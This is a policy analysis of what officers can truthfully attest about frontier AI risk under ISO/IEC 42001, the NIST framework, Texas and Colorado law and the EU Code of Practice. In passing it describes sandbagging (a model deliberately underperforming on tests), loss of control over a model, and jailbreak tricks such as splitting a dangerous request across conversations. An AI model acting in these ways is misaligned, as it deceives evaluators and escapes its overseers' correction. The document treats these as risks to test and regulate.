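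ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, should make certificates from different certification firms easier to compare, but it adds nothing to what a developer must do about its models. If a certificate was issued before then, its first audit also predates the standard, so a checker can ask whether the certifier has applied ISO/IEC 42006 at a later surveillance audit.

### How scope decides what Anthropic's certificate means

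Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier AI developers to obtain accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, issued the certificate. A reader can use these names to check both the certificate and Schellman's competence.

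The announcement is much less specific about scope and names no products. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's elements. A reader could easily conclude that the certificate covers everything the company does.

An Anthropic support article suggests a narrower scope, covering the company's commercial products but not its consumer ones. The article lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. It refers users of the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), including those who use the coding tool Claude Code through those plans, to a separate page. If the certificate does exclude consumer products, whether the same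 model is in scope could depend on whether a business or a member of the public is using it.

A support article is weak evidence of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers, because only the scope statement on the certificate defines that. Anthropic makes its certificate available through its online Trust Center, and anyone who relies on it should quote the scope statement word for word.

The activities in scope matter even more than the products for a statement about catastrophic risk. Neither the announcement nor the support article specifies whether the certificate covers the training of new models, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or the use of unreleased models by Anthropic's own staff. Consider two possible scope statements for any developer:

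- "The provision of our models to business customers through our programming interface." The auditors would have little reason to examine how the company trained its models, or whether a thief could have copied them before release.
- "The design, training, testing and provision of our models." The auditors would have to include all of this work in their sample.

Both certificates would carry the same title and the same standard number, and both companies could announce that they had achieved ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

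The date needs similar care, because the certificate covers procedures and so can extend to a model that did not exist at the first audit, even if no auditor has looked at the work on that model. On the usual three-year cycle, Anthropic's certificate would be due for renewal around the start of 2028.

### What an officer could and could not sign

Suppose that the company with the coding assistant has a current accredited certificate, and that its scope is the business version of the product. The officer could truthfully sign this sentence:

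> "An accredited certifier has certified that the AI management system for our business coding assistant conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and the certificate is in force today."

The officer is reporting someone else's conclusion, and can confirm every part of it with the certificate, the certifier and the accreditation body. The sentence remains true even if the auditors missed something. It is also limited enough that a regulator might reasonably want more.

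The officer could go a little further:

> "At its last audit, the certifier found that we had a process for assessing the AI risks of this product and a statement of applicability justifying our choice of controls."

The standard requires both, so the company could not properly have obtained a certificate without them. The officer should still read the latest audit report first, because a certifier can issue or continue a certificate when it has found only minor failures. If one of those failures concerned the risk assessment, the officer should disclose it. The sentence also refers to the date of the audit, so it doesn't become false if the company's practice gets worse afterwards.

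The officer could not truthfully sign this:

> "Independent auditors have certified that our coding assistant is safe."

The auditors examined whether the company had criteria for acceptable risk and applied them. The company chose those criteria, and the auditors reached no conclusion about the product's safety. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop clients from suggesting that a management system certificate covers a product, so the company might also lose its certificate.

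A second false statement is easier to make by accident:

> "All our AI development conforms to ISO/IEC 42001."

The certificate does not cover the consumer version of the coding assistant. It may not cover the training of the underlying model either, especially if the company buys it from someone else. Even within the scope, the auditors saw only a sample of the work, on particular dates. An officer who wants to sign this sentence needs other evidence, such as internal audits of the whole business.

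The standard's vocabulary makes this mistake more likely. If a management system covers only part of a company, ISO/IEC define "organization" as that part alone, and "top management" as the people who run it. A claim that "top management reviews the AI management system" could be true under these definitions even if the reviewer runs one product team and the chief executive has never seen the results. An attestation should name the business unit and the job titles.

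An officer might also want to claim that the company's controls are effective, which is the claim US securities law settled on. A certificate only partly supports this, because the standard defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the company planned a filter that would stop nine in ten malicious requests, and the filter does so, the control is effective in this sense, even though the tenth request could do enormous damage. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. An officer who signs that controls are effective should therefore specify the intended result and attach evidence that the company achieved it.

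### Consistent measurement and completeness

The standard does fairly well on one part of the SEC's test of consistent measurement, that competent assessors would reach similar conclusions about the same company. Two auditors should agree on whether the company has an AI policy, has carried out an internal audit, and has given a reason for leaving out a control, but they may disagree about whether the reason is good enough. ISO/IEC 42006 should reduce such disagreements by setting common expectations of auditors, but it cannot supply a threshold that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

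Comparisons between companies are a greater problem. Two developers with equally capable models could set very different limits on risk. One might treat any measurable help to people who make malware as unacceptable, and spend months on safeguards. The other might accept the risk unless its model is clearly better than free tools, and release it immediately. Both could document their criteria, apply them faithfully and pass their audits, and their certificates would not show an investor or regulator the difference. The standard requires each company's risk assessments to produce comparable results over time, but this helps only with comparisons within that company.

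The SEC's completeness requirement, that a framework omit nothing that would change the conclusion, is harder still to satisfy. In one sense the standard covers every risk, because its definition of an impact assessment extends to whole societies and an organisation must document and address any risk it identifies. But it does not specify which risks a developer must look for. Clause 4 requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, but nothing in the standard requires the same for whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Annex A also has no control specifically on the theft of model weights. A company can seek separate certification to ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, as Anthropic has done, but readers would need to check the scope of that certificate too.

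The standard is understandably general, since both a sole trader with a chatbot and a frontier developer can use it. A legislature could fill the gaps by listing in law the risks that every assessment must cover, requiring the scope to include training and pre-release testing, and setting the criteria for unacceptable risk. The certificate would then be evidence that the company manages those risks in an orderly way, but most of the benchmark's content would come from the law.

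### Why the EU wrote its own standard

The EU considered ISO/IEC 42001 for a similar purpose and decided against it. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. The quality management system must include a legal compliance strategy, procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, and procedures for reporting serious incidents.

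European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards and can adopt them whole. But the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers on standards for the AI Act, explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard focused on compliance with the Act.

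In 2024, two years before the new standard appeared, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observed that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company can manage a risk to itself by buying insurance, but that does nothing for a job applicant whom its software wrongly rejects. The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards to cover products as well as organisations, and to define clear criteria that assessors could verify. These objections concern international AI standards in general, but ISO/IEC 42001 is open to all of them, even though its impact assessment requires companies to consider people outside the organisation.

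The joint European committee JTC 21 wrote the resulting standard, EN 18286:2026, from scratch. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as a home-grown European standard in which "quality" means compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

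| | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | Responsible AI management in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Quality management that meets the AI Act's requirements |
| Effect under Article 17 of the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers |

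The new standard EN 18286 makes a considerable difference for an officer. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a declaration of conformity that refers to any harmonised standards it used. The declaration can cite EN 18286 as a harmonised standard, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Each harmonised standard for the Act also has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so the officer can see exactly what the presumption of conformity covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the change in saying that the standard "changes everything", because EN 18286 is only the first of a series, and standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to accompany it.

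A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its policies, records and audit procedures for the European standard, EN 18286. It still has to check them against EN 18286 clause by clause, because the certificate does not show that the company meets that standard.

In March 2026, CEN approved the text of ISO/IEC 42001 without modification as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. National standards bodies in more than 30 countries, including the United Kingdom, had until September to adopt it. A certificate could now truthfully refer to a "European standard" on AI management, but the name can mislead, because this edition is not a harmonised standard and carries no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

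EN 18286 is also of limited use to the developers of the most capable models. The Joint Research Centre points out that the Commission's request for standards covered high-risk AI systems and excluded the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. A developer that sells a hiring tool built on its own model could use EN 18286 for the tool's quality management, but not to claim a presumption that it had met its duties for the model itself.

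## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework supports

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has no official certification, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, and each company decides how much of it to apply. An officer who cites it will have to supply most of the detail needed to check the statement. The officer may still have a good reason to cite it, because legislators in Texas and Colorado wrote the framework, or a document built on it, into their AI laws.

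### Functions, subcategories and profiles

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework. NIST published the result, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in 2023 after a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. This process would probably satisfy the SEC's requirement that a control framework come from a body that follows due process and consults the public.

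The framework's core has four functions, which a company that sells a coding assistant might apply like this:

- **Govern:** it decides who is responsible for AI risk and who can stop a release.
- **Map:** it works out who will use the assistant and what could go wrong, including that criminals might use it to write malicious software.
- **Measure:** it tests how easily people can get malicious code out of the assistant.
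- **Manage:** it decides whether to release the assistant, adds safeguards, and plans for incidents.

The functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two. The outcome for Map 1.5, for instance, is that the organisation has determined and documented its risk tolerances, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory.

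A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, such as hiring, or to a technology that many industries use, such as large language models. NIST prescribes no template, so a company can write its own profile. The most relevant profile for developers of chatbots and similar systems is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024. It identifies twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suggests about 200 actions arranged by subcategory. It is a better starting point for a statement about catastrophic risk than the framework itself, which does not mention these weapons. A concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure followed in April 2026, according to NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

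NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its separate Cybersecurity Framework, so a signer should not cite the profile as part of the AI framework. The draft is voluntary too, but Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a de facto benchmark.

### What would satisfy Measure 2.6

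Measure 2.6, on safety, is the subcategory closest to the statement that regulators would like an officer to sign. Each of its several parts needs its own evidence.

| What Measure 2.6 calls for | Evidence an assessor might request | Where two assessors could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for the safety risks identified under Map | A list of those risks, with dated test reports | Whether yearly tests are regular enough for a model that changes every month |
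| A system that "is demonstrated to be safe" | Results from conditions close to real use | How much evidence amounts to a demonstration |
| Remaining risk that "does not exceed the risk tolerance" | A written limit, preferably dated before the tests, and a comparison with the results | Whether the limit was reasonable |
| A system that can "fail safely", especially beyond the limits of its knowledge | Tests with requests that the system was not built to handle | Whether a refusal is enough, or the system must also alert someone |
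| Safety metrics that reflect reliability, live monitoring and response times | Monitoring logs and records of incident drills | How quickly the company must respond |

The Playbook's entry for this subcategory, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6* reproduces, suggests continually comparing safety results with risk tolerances and measuring how long the company takes to respond to incidents, but it does not suggest a passing score.

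Two careful assessors could reach very different conclusions, as a made-up example shows. A developer worries that its model might help untrained people plan a biological attack. It designs a harmless planning task of similar difficulty and decides in advance to tolerate an increase of no more than 15 percentage points in the success rate from access to the model. It then gives the task to 120 volunteers, half of them with the model. Twelve of the 60 with the model succeed (20 per cent), compared with six of the 60 without it (10 per cent).

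The measured rise is 10 points, but with so few volunteers it could be well off the true figure. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 60 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 ± 13 points, or roughly −3 to 23. The first assessor passes the model because the best estimate, 10, is below the limit of 15. The second fails it because the developer had to *demonstrate* that the risk was within tolerance, and these results cannot rule out a rise of 20 points.

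Both readings fit the text, because NIST calls for testing to include measures of uncertainty but does not set a confidence level. A third assessor might reject the study because paid volunteers are unlike determined attackers. The developer could settle the disagreement by recruiting more volunteers or, less creditably, by setting its tolerance at 25 points next time. The first two assessors would then both pass the same model on the same data.

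NIST acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2023, when it listed the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of managing AI risk. On 24 November 2026 the agency asked for public comment on a draft about tests of this kind (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Uplift is the extra help that a person gets from a model, and "SI", for super intelligence, is a term that NIST has begun to use for AI. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST also has a new platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Shared tests would settle some of the disagreement between assessors, but not whether the limit should be 15 points or 25.

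### Why "we comply with the framework" has no fixed meaning

A company that works through all 72 subcategories and one that picks five are both using the framework as NIST intended. NIST writes that "some organizations may choose to select from among the categories and subcategories" and that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". On the Playbook's front page, NIST tells users they may borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to their industry or interests. An officer at the second company who signs "we comply with the NIST framework" has misled most readers, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove the sentence false.

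The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST tells organisations to follow whatever limits the law or their industry has set. If there are none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. Frontier AI developers are mostly in this position. NIST concedes that where people cannot yet agree on how to set tolerances, a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable".

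An officer also cannot report that an outside body has certified the company against the framework. *NIST AI RMF 101*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, confirms that no formal certification exists. A company can pay a consultant to assess it against the framework, but the consultant has to decide what counts as passing.

NIST comes close to a firm rule in one passage, where it writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, "such as where [...] catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the company can manage them sufficiently. A developer that released a model it knew posed a catastrophic risk, without an adequate safeguard, could hardly claim to be following the framework. Most disputes would be about whether the safeguard was adequate, which NIST leaves to the developer to judge.

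### The case for leaving so much open

NIST had good reasons not to set uniform requirements. It wanted a framework that any organisation could use with any AI technology, so it offered "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" instead. A limit on biological uplift would be irrelevant to a company that uses AI to compress video, which is NIST's own example of a system that may not need human oversight. Many industries also have their own safety limits already, and a second set from NIST might conflict with them.

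Fixed tests also go out of date. NIST published the framework two months after the release of ChatGPT, and a list of mandatory tests from that time would have missed much of what developers now worry about. Published thresholds can also distort behaviour. NIST warns that companies may game a measurement or rely on it in unexpected ways. A framework can still help organisations set priorities without prescribing limits. Researchers at UC Berkeley, commenting on a 2022 draft, agreed that it could help organisations decide which risks were most urgent even though it did not prescribe risk tolerance.

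These are strong arguments for flexible guidance on how a company manages itself, but weaker ones for a benchmark, because a regulator checking an officer's attestation needs to know what would make it false. A legislature can keep the flexible guidance and still have a usable benchmark if it puts the risks and limits in the statute, as it could with ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST expects legal requirements to influence risk tolerances. Texas and Colorado cited NIST's documents without adding such risks or limits.

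### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) prohibits a short list of mostly deliberate harms. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. The Act also prohibits intentional unlawful discrimination, systems built solely to infringe constitutional rights, and certain sexual material, including child abuse images. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, or to identify people from biometric data without their consent where that would infringe their rights. A developer whose model accidentally helped someone build a biological weapon would not breach any of these rules.

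Section 552.105(e) lists situations where a defendant "may not be found liable". In one, the defendant discovers its own violation through an internal review process and "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile. The defendant may instead rely on "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems", which would presumably include ISO/IEC 42001.

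Following the profile is therefore not a defence by itself, because the company must also have found the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls the defence "self-discovery". The profile matters only if the company found the violation through an internal review, rather than in another way the section lists, such as a customer complaint or red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws.

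The meaning of "substantially complies" is unclear for a document that consists of suggestions. A company might have taken 150 of the 200 or so actions and skipped every one about weapons. The Act does not define the phrase or specify who has to prove compliance. A defendant would ordinarily have to prove that an exception of this kind applies, so a company should keep records on that assumption.

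The Act separately contains a "rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care", which applies to every defendant, whether or not they follow NIST. This presumption may give defendants little protection, because the prohibitions depend mainly on what the company intended, and a company can act carefully and still have a bad purpose.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation and states in writing that it has done so, provided supporting documents, and changed its policies to prevent further violations. This statement is itself a small attestation requirement, and breaching it carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. Each violation that the company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. An officer in Texas is therefore more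 likely to have to sign a statement about fixing a specific violation than one about the NIST profile.

Digital Policy Alert lists the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) as in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025 despite doubts about whether federal law would eventually override it. In the signing statement that accompanies the Act, he tells state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

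### Colorado: a broader rule that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, gave the NIST framework a larger role. The Act required developers of AI systems and deployers (the companies that use them) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other important matters. An example is a hiring program that wrongly disadvantages older applicants. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could demonstrate that care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the framework. They could use ISO/IEC 42001 instead.

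The Act also gave an affirmative defence to a company that could prove it had discovered and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with the framework. This was stricter than the Texas defence because the company had to comply with the framework however it had found the violation, and had to fix the violation as well as find it. As in Texas, only the attorney general could bring a case. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes fears that private litigants would still try to exploit the Act's ambiguities.

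These provisions never applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the date to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and the attorney general undertook not to enforce the Act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

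The new law focuses on transparency and the rights of people affected by automated decisions. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that it also drops the affirmative defences. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the change removes important safety and testing requirements. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

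A company that built a NIST programme for the 2024 Act can still use it to manage risk, but the programme no longer provides the protection that the Act offered. Some compliance guides from 2024 and 2025 still describe that protection, so anyone drafting a certificate from an older template should remove the reference. Because the Act was repealed, no Colorado court will decide what complying with the framework involves, and such a decision would have been useful in Texas.

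### What NIST's revision does to a law that names the framework

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* records. The most obvious candidate for removal is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Map 1.2 also calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.

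At the end of August 2026, NIST still described the revision as under way and planned to update the Playbook afterwards. Some websites already refer to an "AI RMF 2.0", so a signer who sees that name should check NIST's site before citing it. NIST changes the first digit of the version number for a major revision and the second for a minor one, so "Version 1.0" identifies the 2023 text exactly. The phrase "the NIST framework" will become ambiguous once a new version appears.

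How a revision affects a law depends on how the law refers to the document. The Texas Act refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, so if NIST replaces the profile, the conditions of the Texas defence change immediately and companies get no time to adjust. The Act does not specify whether a court should use the version in force at the time of the violation, of the internal review or of the trial. A company that followed the old version might argue that it is still a "recognized" framework, but relying on that argument would be risky.

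A reference of this kind also lets a federal agency change the effect of a state statute without a vote in the state. Courts in some states have refused to let legislatures adopt future federal changes in advance. A statute could instead name a fixed version, which makes the requirements clear but may leave the law tied to a text that NIST has withdrawn. A state could avoid both problems by naming version 1.0 and letting a state agency approve later versions after a notice period. British regulators already do something similar when they approve revisions to a code of practice.

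Even a change of title could cause trouble. NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), although in September 2026 it still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The Texas Act cites the Generative AI Profile by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". A court would probably treat a renamed edition as the same document, but adding "or any successor document" would remove the doubt.

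### The narrowest attestation

An officer can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the word "comply" and reporting what the company did under one subcategory. The developer in the uplift example could sign this:

> "On 2 November 2026 we finished assessing version 3.1 of our model under subcategory Measure 2.6 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, version 1.0 (January 2023). We assessed one risk, that the model could help untrained people plan a biological attack. Before testing, we set a limit of a 15-point rise in the success rate on the task in Annex A. We measured a rise of 10 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 23 points. Biologists on our staff who did not develop the model ran the test. Annex B lists the safety risks we identified but did not measure, with our reasons. NIST has not reviewed this assessment."

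An assessor can check each sentence of the statement against the company's records. The statement makes clear that the developer chose the limit. Both assessors who disagreed about the model could accept the statement as true, because it gives the interval and leaves the reader to judge the risk. The officer should not add that the remaining risk "does not exceed our tolerance", because the assessors disagreed about that.

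The details about staff and unmeasured risks also come from the framework. Measure 1.3 calls for independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. Measure 1.1 calls for a record of the risks that the company will not or cannot measure, and the *Measure* chapter of NIST's Playbook suggests justifying each omission. Annex B may be the most revealing part of the certificate, since a developer that tested only for biological risks would have to list cyberattacks there.

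A company that wants to preserve the Texas defence needs a longer attestation. Its officer could certify a table of the Generative AI Profile's suggested actions that shows which ones the company took, replaced or skipped, with dates and reasons. If the company prepares the table before any violation comes to light, a court can decide for itself whether the compliance was substantial. The officer should not sign that the company "substantially complies" with the profile, because that would be a legal conclusion about an undefined term.

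## What the EU Code of Practice supports

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has an important advantage over ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a benchmark for frontier AI. It lists risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess, including help with biological weapons. It also requires developers to hold back models whose risks they find unacceptable, and it sets deadlines for reporting to the regulator. But each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, and adherence to the Code has less legal force in the EU than a signer might assume.

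The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, but *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaign groups alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies supporting the experts. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the AI Act. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments, each made up of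 more detailed measures.

### From the framework to the test results

A developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must include the criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards each risk level would require, and who is responsible for what. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

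The Code asks for only a "high-level description" of most of this, so developers can reasonably disagree about how much to write. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, wrote an example framework and marked which parts come from the Code, but it had to add its own interpretation of what the description should include.

The developer then identifies the risks that its model poses. Four are compulsory:

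- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

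The developer must also look for other systemic risks, for example to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and decide which its model poses. An assessor can easily check whether a developer analysed the four compulsory risks. A developer could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or apply parts of the NIST framework, without considering biological weapons. The Code therefore does best of the three documents on the SEC's test of completeness.

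For each risk, the developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm might come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate", but the requirements for testing are more demanding. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least the skills of a relevant attacker. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

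Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The developer can also skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which can be a model on the market before the Code existed. An officer could therefore truthfully attest that the company adheres to the Code even though no outsider tested the model. A certificate should mention any exemption the company used.

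### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The developer must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, based on what the model can do. At least one tier for each risk must be one the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and overall.

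The judgement must include a safety margin. The earlier example of a biological uplift study shows what this changes. The developer had set a limit of a 15-point rise in the success rate and measured a rise of 10 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 23. Under the NIST framework, an assessor could pass the model simply because 10 is less than 15. Under the Code, the developer must add a margin *m* and check whether

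10 + *m* ≤ 15.

The model passes if the margin is 5 points or less. If the developer set the margin at 13 points, the distance from its estimate to the top of the confidence interval, the model would fail. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin that accounts for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model, and the chance that someone will get round the safeguards, but it gives no number or formula. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether this model passes, though both would have to account for the uncertainty.

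The Code also makes it harder for a developer to raise its limit quietly from 15 points to 25. The developer must justify its tiers in the framework, record how and why it changes them, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office would then see the change and the reason for it. The Code does not forbid the higher limit itself.

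### Safeguards against misuse and theft

The Code's brief commitment on safety mitigations requires safeguards to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The Code gives examples, such as filtering inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users, but does not require any particular one.

What counts as appropriate depends partly on what other developers do. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of advanced models accept as the best available, and it often calls for developers to match or exceed the state of the art. In the earlier example, the developer's safeguards failed when users split a dangerous request across several conversations. Competitors had already defended against this trick, so the developer might have fallen short of the Code itself. An officer who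 can truthfully attest in March that the safeguards are appropriate may be unable to do so in September, even if the company has changed nothing.

The security commitment is much more concrete. The developer sets a Security Goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to keep out. These must include a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, 256-bit encryption of stored model weights, and background checks on staff who could gain access to the weights. A developer can use an alternative measure that achieves the same objective. An assessor can check most of this list item by item, and ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing comparable.

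A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

### The Model Report and the people responsible

Before release, the developer compiles a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from picking only the most reassuring samples.

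The AI Office normally receives the report by the release date, but does not have to approve it before release. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. An officer who signs on the day of release should state whether the AI Office has the full report or the interim one.

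The developer must update the report if something significantly undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new capability. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. If it changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The Code does not require anybody to sign the Model Report. The nearest equivalent is that a framework or report counts as "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. A legislature that wanted a signature would have to add one, but the Code would help it choose the signer. Under Commitment 8, the developer must assign four responsibilities:

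- overseeing the company's risk management;
- managing the risks themselves;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- giving the board assurance that it is adequate.

The Code presumes that a developer has met this measure if it follows a more detailed arrangement. Under that arrangement, a board committee or independent body oversees the work. Executives who run research or products manage the risks, while a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. An audit function provides assurance. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, an AI law could require two signatures, one from the executive who wants to release the model and one from the executive who monitors its risks.

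This is the only measure in the chapter with its own presumption, but its meaning is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8, focuses on this measure as the one most in need of clarification. It includes a detailed checklist that an officer could use when deciding whether the company qualifies for the presumption.

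### Reporting incidents

If a model is involved in a serious incident, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

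The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer must report even a suspected causal link if it is reasonably likely. An officer who attests that the developer reported every incident on time therefore needs a record of when staff first knew of the model's involvement. The developer must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

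### Facts and judgements in the ten commitments

Nearly every commitment combines facts that an assessor can check with judgements that the developer makes.

| Commitment | Can be checked as true or false | Rests on the developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | The developer confirmed it at least two weeks before release and sent it to the AI Office within five business days | Whether the framework is state of the art |
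| 2. Identifying risks | The developer included all four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| 3. Analysing risks | The developer tested the model and gave outside evaluators access | Whether the tests were rigorous and the estimates sound |
| 4. Accepting risks | Measurable tiers exist, and the developer made a decision before release | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
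| 5. Safety mitigations | The safeguards in the Model Report are in operation | Whether they are robust enough |
| 6. Security mitigations | Each listed measure, or a documented alternative, is in place | Whether the alternative is as good |
| 7. Model Report | The AI Office has it, with all the required contents | Whether the justification is convincing |
| 8. Responsibility | Particular people and bodies hold the four responsibilities | Whether they have enough resources and a healthy risk culture |
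| 9. Incidents | Reports met the deadlines | When a suspicion became reasonably likely |
| 10. Documentation | The developer keeps the required records for at least ten years after release | How much the public needs to see |

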